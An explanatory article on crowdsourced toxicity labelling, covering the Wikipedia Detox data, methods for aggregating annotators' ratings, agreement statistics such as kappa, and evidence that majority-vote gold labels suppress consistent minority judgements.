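# Collecting Crowdsourced Judgements of Toxicity and Other Subjective Properties Without Reducing Them to One Label

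## How crowds label toxicity, and how one label is made from many

Crowdsourced annotation is the practice of paying many people, usually strangers reached through a website, to judge pieces of data. Researchers use it to build datasets for training and testing software that recognises toxic comments or unsafe chatbot answers. Each piece of data is an *item* (here, mostly a comment), each person who judges it is an *annotator*, and one annotator's answer about one item is a *rating*. In *repeated annotation*, the researcher who commissions the work, called the *requester*, buys K ratings for each of the dataset's N items. Most requesters then reduce each item's K ratings to a single *gold label*, which later users of the data treat as correct.

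Combining many labels into one loses little information when the question is whether a photograph shows a cat. Toxicity is a subjective property, because the answer depends partly on who is reading. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adopts a common definition of toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition doesn't specify who "someone" is. A remark that drives one reader away may seem like ordinary banter to another, without either of them misreading it.

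### The Wikipedia toxicity data

The standard example of crowdsourced toxicity labelling is the Wikipedia Detox project, a collaboration between the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The project paid workers on the platform CrowdFlower to rate comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) describes the toxicity data as 100,000 comments, each rated ten times on a scale from -2 to 2, by about 3,500 workers in total. The 100,000 figure is low; *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports 159,463 texts. The project also contributed to Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, which will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition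 Period*.

Crowd workers do short, repetitive tasks. They log in, pick a task from a list, read a page of instructions and start answering. Some requesters first explain the purpose of the task. Georgia Tech's *Full Instructions* for a task on offensive language begin with the reason for the research: chatbots pick up stereotypes from the human conversations they learn from. In the Wikipedia task, workers saw a comment, the line "Rate the toxicity of this comment" and five possible answers, which *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces. The table lists the answers with their scores, next to ten ratings of an invented comment.

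| Answer | Score | Ratings of the invented comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic | -2 | 2 |
| Toxic | -1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Healthy contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Very healthy contribution | 2 | 0 |

The task instructions described a "very toxic" comment as one "very likely to make you leave a discussion". Because the wording refers to "you", each worker reports a personal reaction, so two workers can answer truthfully and still differ.

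Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built a sister dataset on personal attacks as part of the same project. They extracted 63 million comments from Wikipedia's edit history, tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 of them, and kept the wording on which workers agreed most. Only 0.9% of a random sample were attacks, too few to train software on, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others; 16.9% of those were attacks. Workers had to score at least 70% on a test of ten questions with known answers, which excluded roughly the worst 2%, and the team mixed further test questions at random among the real ones. At least ten workers then rated each comment. Two of these choices push towards agreement before the ratings are combined, because the team picked the question that divided workers least, and a sincere worker with an unusual idea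 of what counts as an attack could fail the test.

The workers who rated toxicity skewed young and male. Binns and colleagues report that 55.6% were men and 28.6% were women, with the rest unstated or other. Balayn and Bozzon found 1,862 workers between 18 and 30 but only 30 workers older than 60.

### From ten ratings to one label

*Aggregation* is any rule that turns several ratings of an item into one value. The simplest rule is *majority vote*, which makes the most common rating the gold label. For the invented comment, "neither" wins with five ratings. If the requester first merges the two toxic answers into "toxic" and the other three into "not toxic", "not toxic" wins six to four. Jigsaw used majority vote when it turned the Wikipedia ratings into a public machine-learning competition, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes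 a copy of the data with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, each labeled 1 if most annotators called it toxic and 0 otherwise. The label is the same whether the annotators split six to four or all ten agreed.

Averaging uses the whole scale. The ten ratings in the table average -0.5, so a requester who calls anything below zero toxic would label the item toxic, while the majority vote would not. The five "neither" ratings win the vote but add nothing to the sum, so the four toxic ratings outweigh the one healthy rating. The label also depends on the cut-off. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) uses posts that six people rated on a five-point scale, and counts a post as toxic if its average rating exceeds 2.5. Under that rule, a post rated 1, 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 (average 2.83) counts as toxic, although four of the six raters put it near the harmless end.

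In expert adjudication, two or three experts label each item, and a person, rather than a calculation, then settles their differences. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reports that most large language datasets were made this way, but that the method is too expensive for very large projects. Adjudication is good at catching slips, but on a subjective item the adjudicator's label is another opinion, given more authority than the rest.

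The fourth method is statistical. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to a crowd, their model has three sets of unknowns: the true category of every item, the share of items in each category, and a table for each annotator that gives the probability of each answer for each true category. The computer starts from a rough guess, such as the majority votes. It then uses the current error tables to estimate how probable each category is for each item, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

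*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case in which the model's label differs from the majority vote. Suppose we call its two categories toxic and not toxic, and 20% of items are toxic. Annotators 1 and 2 rate an item toxic, but annotator 3 does not. Each annotator's estimated labelling habits are as follows.

| | Says "toxic" when the item is toxic | Says "toxic" when it is not |
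|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Annotator 2 | 65% | 30% |
| Annotator 3 | 90% | 20% |

For each category, multiply its share of items by the probability of the three answers that came in:

- Toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Not toxic: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each number by their sum gives a probability of 0.11 for toxic and 0.89 for not toxic. The result favors the third annotator's label over the other two because the first two annotators often label non-toxic items as toxic, the third seldom misses a toxic item, and toxic items are rare. The same calculation handles a *spammer*, someone who answers without judging the items, because answers unrelated to the true category cancel out. Later methods such as MACE and CrowdTruth also score the annotators.

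All four methods, as requesters usually use them, assume that each item has one correct answer and that any rating that departs from it is an error. The errors are outvoted, averaged out, or corrected by an expert, or a model estimates how common they are. Dawid and Skene's model is the most sophisticated of the four, but its sophistication can make things worse on subjective items. Suppose a tenth of the crowd consistently reads a word as a slur and everyone else reads it as slang. The model cannot represent both readings as right, so it will assign the minority a high false-alarm rate and discount their "toxic" ratings. The more they rate, the more precise that estimate becomes. Balayn and Bozzon find the same single-answer assumption in the Wikipedia data, whose makers considered whether labels were correct but ignored the workers' subjectivity.

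### Why annotators disagree

How harmful the assumption is depends on why annotators disagree. Uma and colleagues list five sources of disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues build a longer taxonomy for toxicity, but four sources are enough for most purposes.

Workers can disagree because the task is unclear. Wulczyn and colleagues' personal-attack question had a separate box for attacks that a comment only reports or quotes, with "Bob said Henri sucks" as an example. The toxicity question had no such box, so workers who saw a sentence like this had to guess whether a quoted insult counts, and different workers will have guessed differently.

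A comment may be ambiguous, or the worker may lack context. For example, the invented comment "Great edit, genius" could be thanks or a sneer, and only the earlier exchange, which the worker may not see, would show which was meant.

Some disagreement between annotators probably comes from carelessness. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, had students re-rate 1,983 comments from the Jigsaw competition and mark any vulgar words. One comment calls someone dumb and ends with an unmistakable obscenity, which two of the five annotators left unmarked, most likely through inattention.

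Another comment from the same dataset tells an editor that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". The wording is clear, but some readers take it as an insult to the editor and others as harsh criticism of the edits. A new group of annotators would probably split again, because people perceive the comment differently. Disagreement that recurs for this reason is called *systematic disagreement*.

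Pachinger and colleagues examined why five annotators had split three to two on each of 60 comments. They judged that 46 comments involved something subjective, 4 lacked context, and 11 had a definite answer that two or three annotators had missed. Some comments fell into more than one category. The sample is small, the annotators were data science students, mostly from Eastern Europe, and sorting the comments also required judgement. Still, in close splits on toxicity, differences of opinion seem much more common than errors.

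Zhang and colleagues offer a way, in principle, to tell the kinds of disagreement apart. Giving annotators more context, time or expertise reduces unintended disagreement but not disagreement rooted in belief and opinion. Few requesters can afford to run that test on every item. The problem with *annotator filtering*, the removal of all ratings by people judged unreliable, is that a single odd rating looks the same whether the annotator disagreed with the others or wasn't paying attention.

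### Describing disagreement in numbers

The *label distribution* of an item is the share of annotators who gave each answer. For the invented comment in the first table, it is 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Wulczyn and colleagues give an example with two answers: if seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, its distribution is [0.3, 0.7]. Majority vote would record [0, 1], the same as if all ten had agreed. Some datasets publish these shares directly. Civil Comments contains 1.8 million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017, and each score is the fraction of annotators who saw the property in question, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). A label distribution used as a training target is called a *soft label*. A distribution doesn't show who gave which rating, so a requester who needs that information has to keep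 *annotator-level labels*, each tied to an anonymous identifier.

Agreement across a whole dataset needs a different measure, since two people who both answer "not toxic" nearly every time will agree often without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose annotators A and B rate the same 100 comments:

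| | B: toxic | B: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 10 | 10 |
| A: not toxic | 10 | 70 |

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments and agree on 80, so their observed agreement is $p_o$ = 0.80. Each says "toxic" 20% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68), or about 0.38.

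Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if one answer dominates. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 0.905, and two annotators who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of -0.05. Toxicity data can easily have this problem because attacks are rare in a random sample of Wikipedia comments. Shared bias inflates kappa, because two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

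Papers on crowd datasets more often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows different workers to rate different comments and computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled ratings. Wulczyn and colleagues report an alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks, and Pachinger and colleagues report 0.57 for offensiveness. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. These values indicate poor datasets if each comment has a single correct answer, but careful workers who see the comments differently would produce the same values, and neither alpha nor kappa can distinguish the two cases.

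### Perspectivism

In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed seven "myths" of human annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. They argued that "disagreement is signal, not noise". Soon afterwards, Wulczyn and colleagues conceded that a comment in the Wikipedia data may have no single true class, and trained some of their models on label distributions. Binns and colleagues, who also used the Wikipedia data, concluded that no classifier of offensive speech can be neutral, because the labels always reflect somebody's norms.

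Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, grouped such work under the name *perspectivism*, the position that researchers should keep differing ratings through collection, training and evaluation. They apply it beyond matters of taste, citing research in which clinicians disagreed on more than half of Parkinson's identifications and group deliberation did not remove all of the disagreement. In the weak form of perspectivism, researchers collect and consult many ratings but may still reduce them to one label, while the strong form requires keeping every rating through training and testing. The original Wikipedia release includes individual workers' ratings, so researchers can use it for either form. The competition version gives only a single 0 or 1 per comment, so they cannot use it for the strong form.

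## What is lost when disagreement is reduced to one label

Reducing an item's ratings to one gold label discards information about how the annotators split. If the same workers are in the minority on comment after comment, the gold labels also leave out their view almost entirely. This biases the dataset, and buying more ratings makes the bias worse.

### Splits that the label does not record

Balayn and Bozzon print several of the Wikipedia comments with their ten ratings. In one, an editor complains that somebody "told me to stick my head in a bucket of lava". Six workers rated the comment toxic, three chose "neither" and one thought it a healthy contribution. Majority vote labels it toxic, the same label that an obscene threat would get from all ten. Another comment, "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking", drew five toxic ratings, three "neither" and two healthy. Merging these into toxic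 and not toxic produces a tie, so the label depends on the tie-breaking rule.

If the ten workers resemble the site's readers, about 60% of readers would agree with the label on the lava comment, and nearly all would agree with the label on the threat. A moderator who removes both comments can't tell from the labels which removal many readers would dispute. The cut-off also exaggerates small differences, since comments with four and six toxic ratings get opposite labels.

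Full agreement can be rare. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. They chose among several degrees of toxicity and also answered whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform, so they disagreed more often than they would have on a yes-or-no question.

Annotators disagree especially often about the items that a toxicity dataset is meant to find. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of 24,000 tweets on which crowd workers had an agreement score of 92%. A majority of workers called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and all of them did so for only 1.3%. At least one worker therefore disagreed with the majority on roughly three-quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza,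 Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In its test set, the workers disagreed on 68% of the posts whose final label was "offensive" and 36% of those whose final label was "normal".

### Why more ratings do not help a minority

Suppose 30% of a large pool of annotators find a comment toxic and 70% do not, and each would give the same answer if asked again. A requester draws K of them at random and takes the majority vote. For odd K, the probability that the gold label is "toxic" is

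$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{K-k}$$

With five ratings, a "toxic" majority requires at least three "toxic" ratings. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the probability of a "toxic" majority is about 0.16.

| Ratings bought (K) | Probability that the gold label is "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
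| 11 | 0.08 |
| 101 | below 0.0001 |

The table also applies when everyone would consider the comment harmless but each worker clicks the wrong answer 30% of the time. The probability of a wrong label then falls from 0.30 with one rating to 0.08 with eleven. Requesters buy repeated ratings because they reduce random errors in this way. But when the 30% mean what they answer, the same numbers are the probability that the label matches their view, so a vote of eleven preserves that view less often than a single rating does.

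Majority voting is more unfair when the same people are always in the minority. Suppose 100 annotators all rate the same 100 comments, and 30 of them find each comment toxic. If those 30 are a random group each time, every annotator is outvoted on about 30 comments. If they are the same 30 people each time, they are outvoted on all 100 comments and the other 70 people never are. Every comment's label distribution is 0.3 toxic and 0.7 non-toxic in both cases, so only annotator-level labels would show that 30 people had no influence on the gold labels in the second case.

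Small groups fare even worse. Suppose a slur is aimed at a group that makes up 5% of the rater pool, and only its members recognise it. With five ratings, the chance that at least one comes from a member is 23%, and the chance that members form a majority of three or more is about 0.1%. The people best placed to judge the comment would almost never decide its label unless the requester deliberately recruited them.

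### How often real annotators lose the vote

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested whether majority labels fit all annotators equally well. They used three datasets that had kept each annotator's ratings, covering eight yes-or-no tasks: one on hate speech, one on sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), and one for each of six emotions.

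| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Ratings | Ratings per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | about 4,800 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | 40 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | about 2,600 |

If the majority labels represented all annotators equally, Cohen's kappa between each annotator's ratings and the majority labels of the same items would be about the same for everyone. It more or less was for joy, but for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. More than 450 of the sentiment annotators, about a third, also had very low agreement with the majority.

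The sentiment dataset also includes demographic information about the annotators. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, so the comparison excludes the smallest minorities.

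The racial gap in agreement with the majority is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation is about 0.26. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen White annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does. With no gap, the chance would be 50%. The significance test's degrees of freedom also imply 2,390 scores, although the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the test counted some people more than once, the true p-value is higher than 0.03. The evidence that majority labels fit some individuals much better than others is stronger than the evidence that they disfavour a racial group.

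In the Wikipedia toxicity data, Balayn and Bozzon removed the spammers and counted how often each remaining worker disagreed with the majority vote. Only 10.5% of workers always agreed with it. Another 51% disagreed about 15% of the time, and 4.5% disagreed at least 20% of the time. By their figures, the average worker supplied nearly 300 ratings, so a worker who rated that many comments and disagreed 15% of the time was outvoted on more than 40 of them.

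Most Wikipedia comments are harmless and easy to judge, so an overall disagreement rate of 15% can mean a much higher rate on the difficult ones. If nobody disagrees about eight comments in ten, a worker who differs from the majority on 15% of all comments must differ on three-quarters of the rest, which are the comments for which a moderator most needs the label.

In an earlier paper on the same data, *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) removed 50 spammers and reported a very different share of workers who always agree with the majority, 0.09%. The statistic is sensitive to how many comments each worker rates, because someone who rates ten can easily match the majority on all of them, while someone who rates a thousand almost certainly won't. By either figure, nearly all the workers the researchers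 kept sometimes disagreed with the majority.

### Whether the outvoted workers are merely careless

Annotators may also have low agreement with the majority because they were careless, misunderstood the task or cheated. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that this may be true of some. Their analysis can't show how many, because it doesn't test whether people give the same answer when they label the same item twice.

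Luck accounts for part of the spread in the sentiment scores, because each person gave only 40 ratings. If every annotator had the same underlying kappa of 0.4 and the two labels were equally common, about one annotator in five would still score below 0.3 after 40 ratings. But luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of only about 0.15, and the reported figure is 0.26, so the annotators do seem to differ. The disgust result doesn't have the problem of too few ratings, since the emotion annotators gave thousands each.

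Each annotator's own vote also helps decide the majority, which inflates their agreement with it. The sentiment items have about four ratings each. If four people rated by flipping coins, and another coin flip broke ties, each would have an average kappa of 0.375 with their own majority, instead of the 0 that chance agreement should give. The averages of 0.37 and 0.42 therefore reflect much weaker agreement than they appear to. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing each annotator with the majority vote of all the others. This correction would lower the scores, but it wouldn't show whether the annotators were inattentive or the sentences divided attentive people.

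The measure of agreement also affects how a lazy worker appears. Most spammers in the Wikipedia data gave the same favourable answer every time, and since most comments were not toxic, they usually agreed with the majority. When Balayn and colleagues removed suspected spammers, the disagreement rates of the remaining workers went up, so the disagreement in that dataset does not come mainly from people who always click the same button. By contrast, anyone who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, however often that answer matches the majority. Some of the 27 annotators with low scores on disgust may have hardly ever chosen "disgust", perhaps because they preferred to call the same texts angry.

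Better evidence comes from studies that checked the annotators independently. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic labelled as sexist or not, each by three native speakers of the dialect. They hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and every annotator got at least 95% of these right. They also repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and annotators gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time. The three annotators still disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

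The repeated comments give an estimate of how many splits inconsistency could cause. Suppose the three annotators have the same view of a comment, but each departs from it with probability e. One annotator would then give different answers on two occasions with probability 2e(1 - e), and the three would split with probability 3e(1 - e), which is 1.5 times as large. Annotators changed their answers 6.6% of the time, so inconsistency should split them on about 10% of comments, less than a third of the splits that occurred. The estimate rests on only 96 comments, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers. But even if the true rate of changed answers were 10%, inconsistency would explain fewer than half of the splits.

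Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether workers who disagreed had relied on the same words. HateXplain's workers highlighted the words that led them to their labels, so a worker who misread a post should tend to highlight different words from the others. The researchers looked at posts on which workers disagreed only about whether the text was hateful or offensive. For each pair of workers with different labels, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was at least 0.3 for 73% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Workers who hadn't read the post would be unlikely to overlap this much. The overlap doesn't prove that the workers held different values, and the researchers accept that with three workers per post, any single two-to-one split could still be a mistake.

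Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, had an expert judge 100 disagreements from each of two sexism datasets. The expert could reasonably justify the minority's label in 69% of cases in one dataset and 76% in the other. This test is lenient because a label can be justifiable even if the worker chose it by accident. Even so, the expert dismissed about a quarter to a third of the disagreements as noise, so a requester who keeps every rating will also keep many errors.

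Experienced moderators also disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum, who routinely apply its rules, disagreed with one another on 29% of removed posts.

These designs make random carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, but they are less able to rule out consistent misunderstanding. An annotator who thinks that quoted insults count as toxic will give the same answer on every repeat and may pass a test made up of clear cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) adds that a careful annotator may think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. None of the studies can establish whether a particular rating reflects error, dissent or a forced choice, which requires the tests for telling bad annotators from dissenting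 ones.

### Errors that majority labels conceal

A model trained on majority labels learns to predict the majority's answer, and testing it on majority labels measures only how well it does that. Balayn and colleagues compared the options using a simple statistical classifier and a selection of Wikipedia comments in which disputed ones were well represented.

| Training labels | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy on separate ratings |
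|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Separate ratings | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Switching between majority labels and workers' separate ratings changed the classifier's overall accuracy by one point when done in the training data and by six points when done in the test data. Testing against the separate ratings exposed errors that the majority labels had hidden. The classifier was also less accurate for workers who disagreed more with the majority. Adding each worker's age, gender and education as inputs improved accuracy for the workers who disagreed most, but not overall.

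In their later paper, Balayn and Bozzon found that a model trained on majority votes performed about equally well across groups defined by age, gender and education. Workers in all these groups disagreed with the majority to a similar degree, so the people the model served badly were spread across the groups. A developer who checked only for demographic bias would have missed them.

Gordon and colleagues estimated the highest score a toxicity classifier could get when judged against individual annotators' opinions. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models for Jigsaw's toxicity task reach about 0.95 on majority labels. The researchers estimated how often annotators depart from their own usual answer, using repeated questions where a dataset had them, and removed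 that much noise from the ratings. A hypothetical classifier that predicts every majority label correctly then scored only 0.73 against the annotators' individual opinions. The same correction made little difference in object recognition, where people mostly agree. Because the researchers had already removed the noise from annotators' inconsistency, the drop from 1 to 0.73 reflects people who would reject the majority's answer on reflection.

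Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, on HateXplain's majority labels. It was right on 69% of test posts overall, but on 80% of those where the workers agreed and only 58% of those where they didn't. When it was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its confidence still averaged 0.71, so a moderator would get little warning. Some of the gap in accuracy comes from the test labels. After a two-to-one split, three new workers could easily produce the opposite label, which would make some of the model's "errors" correct.

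Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar gap with newer models. They compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model, with two smaller Arabic models trained on the majority labels. Each was wrong on 30–45% of the comments the annotators disagreed on and 9–23% of the others. GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall score of 0.80 (1 is perfect) and the better Arabic model 0.77, but the two kinds of model made nearly opposite mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, often on religious advice about modest dress that no annotator had called sexist. The Arabic models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A platform that chose between them by overall score would not know whether it risked removing religious discussion or leaving sexist comments up.

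The same study shows that a model can be marked wrong for agreeing with an annotator when the test uses majority labels. The researchers examined 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women. The majority had called each comment not sexist, but at least one of the leading models had flagged it. For each of 14 comments, one of the three annotators had also called it sexist. The test counted a model as wrong for flagging any of those 14, even though a native speaker who had passed every quality check gave the same answer.

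Majority vote can also make whole categories rarer in a dataset. One of the datasets that Pandya and colleagues studied divides sexist posts into eleven types, and three annotators choose a type for each post. Five of the types, including threats and dehumanising language, are harder to spot and often more harmful. They made up 10.9% of the labels under majority vote, but 26.1% when the researchers used the least common answer for each post. When annotators could reasonably choose either a slur or dehumanisation, most chose the slur because it was easier to see. The least common answers include accidental clicks as well as perceptive readings, so 26.1% is not the true share. But a model trained on the majority labels would have few examples of the subtler types to learn from, and in the researchers' tests such models almost never predicted condescending explanations or backhanded compliments.

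Leaving disputed questions out of a test can mislead developers about which model is better. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on 300 TikTok posts. On whether a post was political, where annotators mostly agreed, the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 did equally well. On whether a post was intolerant, where annotators often disagreed, the researchers compared each model's answers with the share of annotators who said yes. The smaller model's average squared error was 0.17 and the larger model's was 0.31. The models are no longer current and the sample is small, but a test limited to the political question would have missed this difference.

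Developers now often replace human raters with a language model after checking it against human gold labels. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity on the Civil Comments data. The usual checks selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable answer. That mistake would affect every later toxicity measurement made with the judge.

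A majority label is good enough for some purposes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of them, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Both groups' labels nevertheless ranked the six chatbots in the same order, because the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. With ten chatbots, whose scores would be closer together, Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the group would alter the order. Averaging can't cancel out these differences for a content filter, because it has to decide about one comment at a time.

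## Writing the question: instructions, context and answer scales

Before writing a question about toxicity, a requester has to decide whose judgement the answers should record. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to label text. *Descriptive annotation* asks annotators for their own views, as a survey does. *Prescriptive annotation* asks them to apply a written policy, whatever their own views.

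### Asking for a view or for a ruling

A company that moderates a platform usually wants prescriptive labels, because it has to enforce one set of rules on everybody. In 2021 a whistleblower shared the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. When two annotators disagree under such a policy, either one of them has misapplied it or the policy has a gap, and the requester can correct either problem. Anyone who reads the rules can also challenge them. The drawbacks are that good rules take expertise to write, annotators need training to apply them, and whoever writes the rules decides whose view of toxicity counts.

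A researcher who wants to know how people perceive a comment needs descriptive labels, which record annotators' own judgements, because making annotators follow a labelling policy would suppress the differences under study. As with a survey, the researcher then has to say which population the annotators represent, and can't use agreement between them as a measure of quality.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They randomly assigned 60 British workers to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had split two to one on each tweet. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech and could consult detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence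 definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was asked about criteria, not personal feelings, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their opinions. They also tended to disagree about the same tweets. A short definition seems to leave people using their own judgement, and many hate speech datasets give their annotators nothing more. The researchers chose disputed tweets, so all three groups would probably agree more on ordinary ones.

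High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rule, but the rule can still be a bad one. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their annotators to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

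### Datasets that mix the two

Many datasets fall between the two designs. Of the 11 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, one gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, but some called for a personal reaction, such as whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. Another gave a brief definition that depended partly on what the annotator thought the writer intended.

Suppose ten annotators split six to four in favour of calling a comment hateful. If the question was descriptive, the split estimates that about 60% of people like them find the comment hateful. If they were applying a policy, at least four of them made a mistake or the policy doesn't cover the case. In a mixed dataset, some annotators followed the criteria and others followed their feelings, and nobody can tell who did which. The 60% therefore can't be used as an estimate of public perception, and the majority label may not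 reflect the policy.

The Wikipedia toxicity project asked workers for personal reactions but screened them with test questions that had fixed correct answers. Such questions suit a survey of reactions only if no one could sincerely give a different answer.

Using a well-made dataset for the wrong purpose causes similar trouble. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, points out that descriptive labels are unsuitable for training a filter meant to catch only explicit hate, because some annotators will also have flagged hints and insinuations. Later users can avoid this mistake only if the requester publishes the instructions. Documentation templates such as *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) have a place for them.

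### Removing accidental disagreement

Requesters who want to record differences of opinion still need to avoid disagreements that arise because annotators were judging different things. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* identifies ambiguity and vagueness as two causes of such disagreements. A task is ambiguous if annotators lack the context to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. Adding context fixes ambiguity but not vagueness.

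Balayn and Bozzon went through disputed comments from the Wikipedia data and suggested why the ten workers who rated each one disagreed. The table merges "toxic" with "very toxic".

| Comment | Toxic | Neither | Healthy | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everywhere, you were also very disruptive as well." | 3 | 5 | 2 | No context: a fact or a criticism? |
| "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking." | 5 | 3 | 2 | No context about who is speaking to whom |
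| Thanks an editor for protecting pages from "gutless vandals" | 4 | 2 | 4 | No rule for mixed sentiment |
| "The transition between the first two paragraphs is horrible." | 3 | 1 | 6 | No rule for constructive criticism in harsh words |
| "What the hell is wrong with this thing?" | 6 | 3 | 1 | No rule for comments without a target, or differing perception |
| Reports being told to stick one's head in lava | 6 | 3 | 1 | Differing perception |

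For the top two comments, the requester can show the earlier messages and say who wrote them. Annotators who still disagree are then more likely to be disagreeing about the same thing. But the added context takes time to read, and if the software will be given only single comments, the labels will depend on information it doesn't have.

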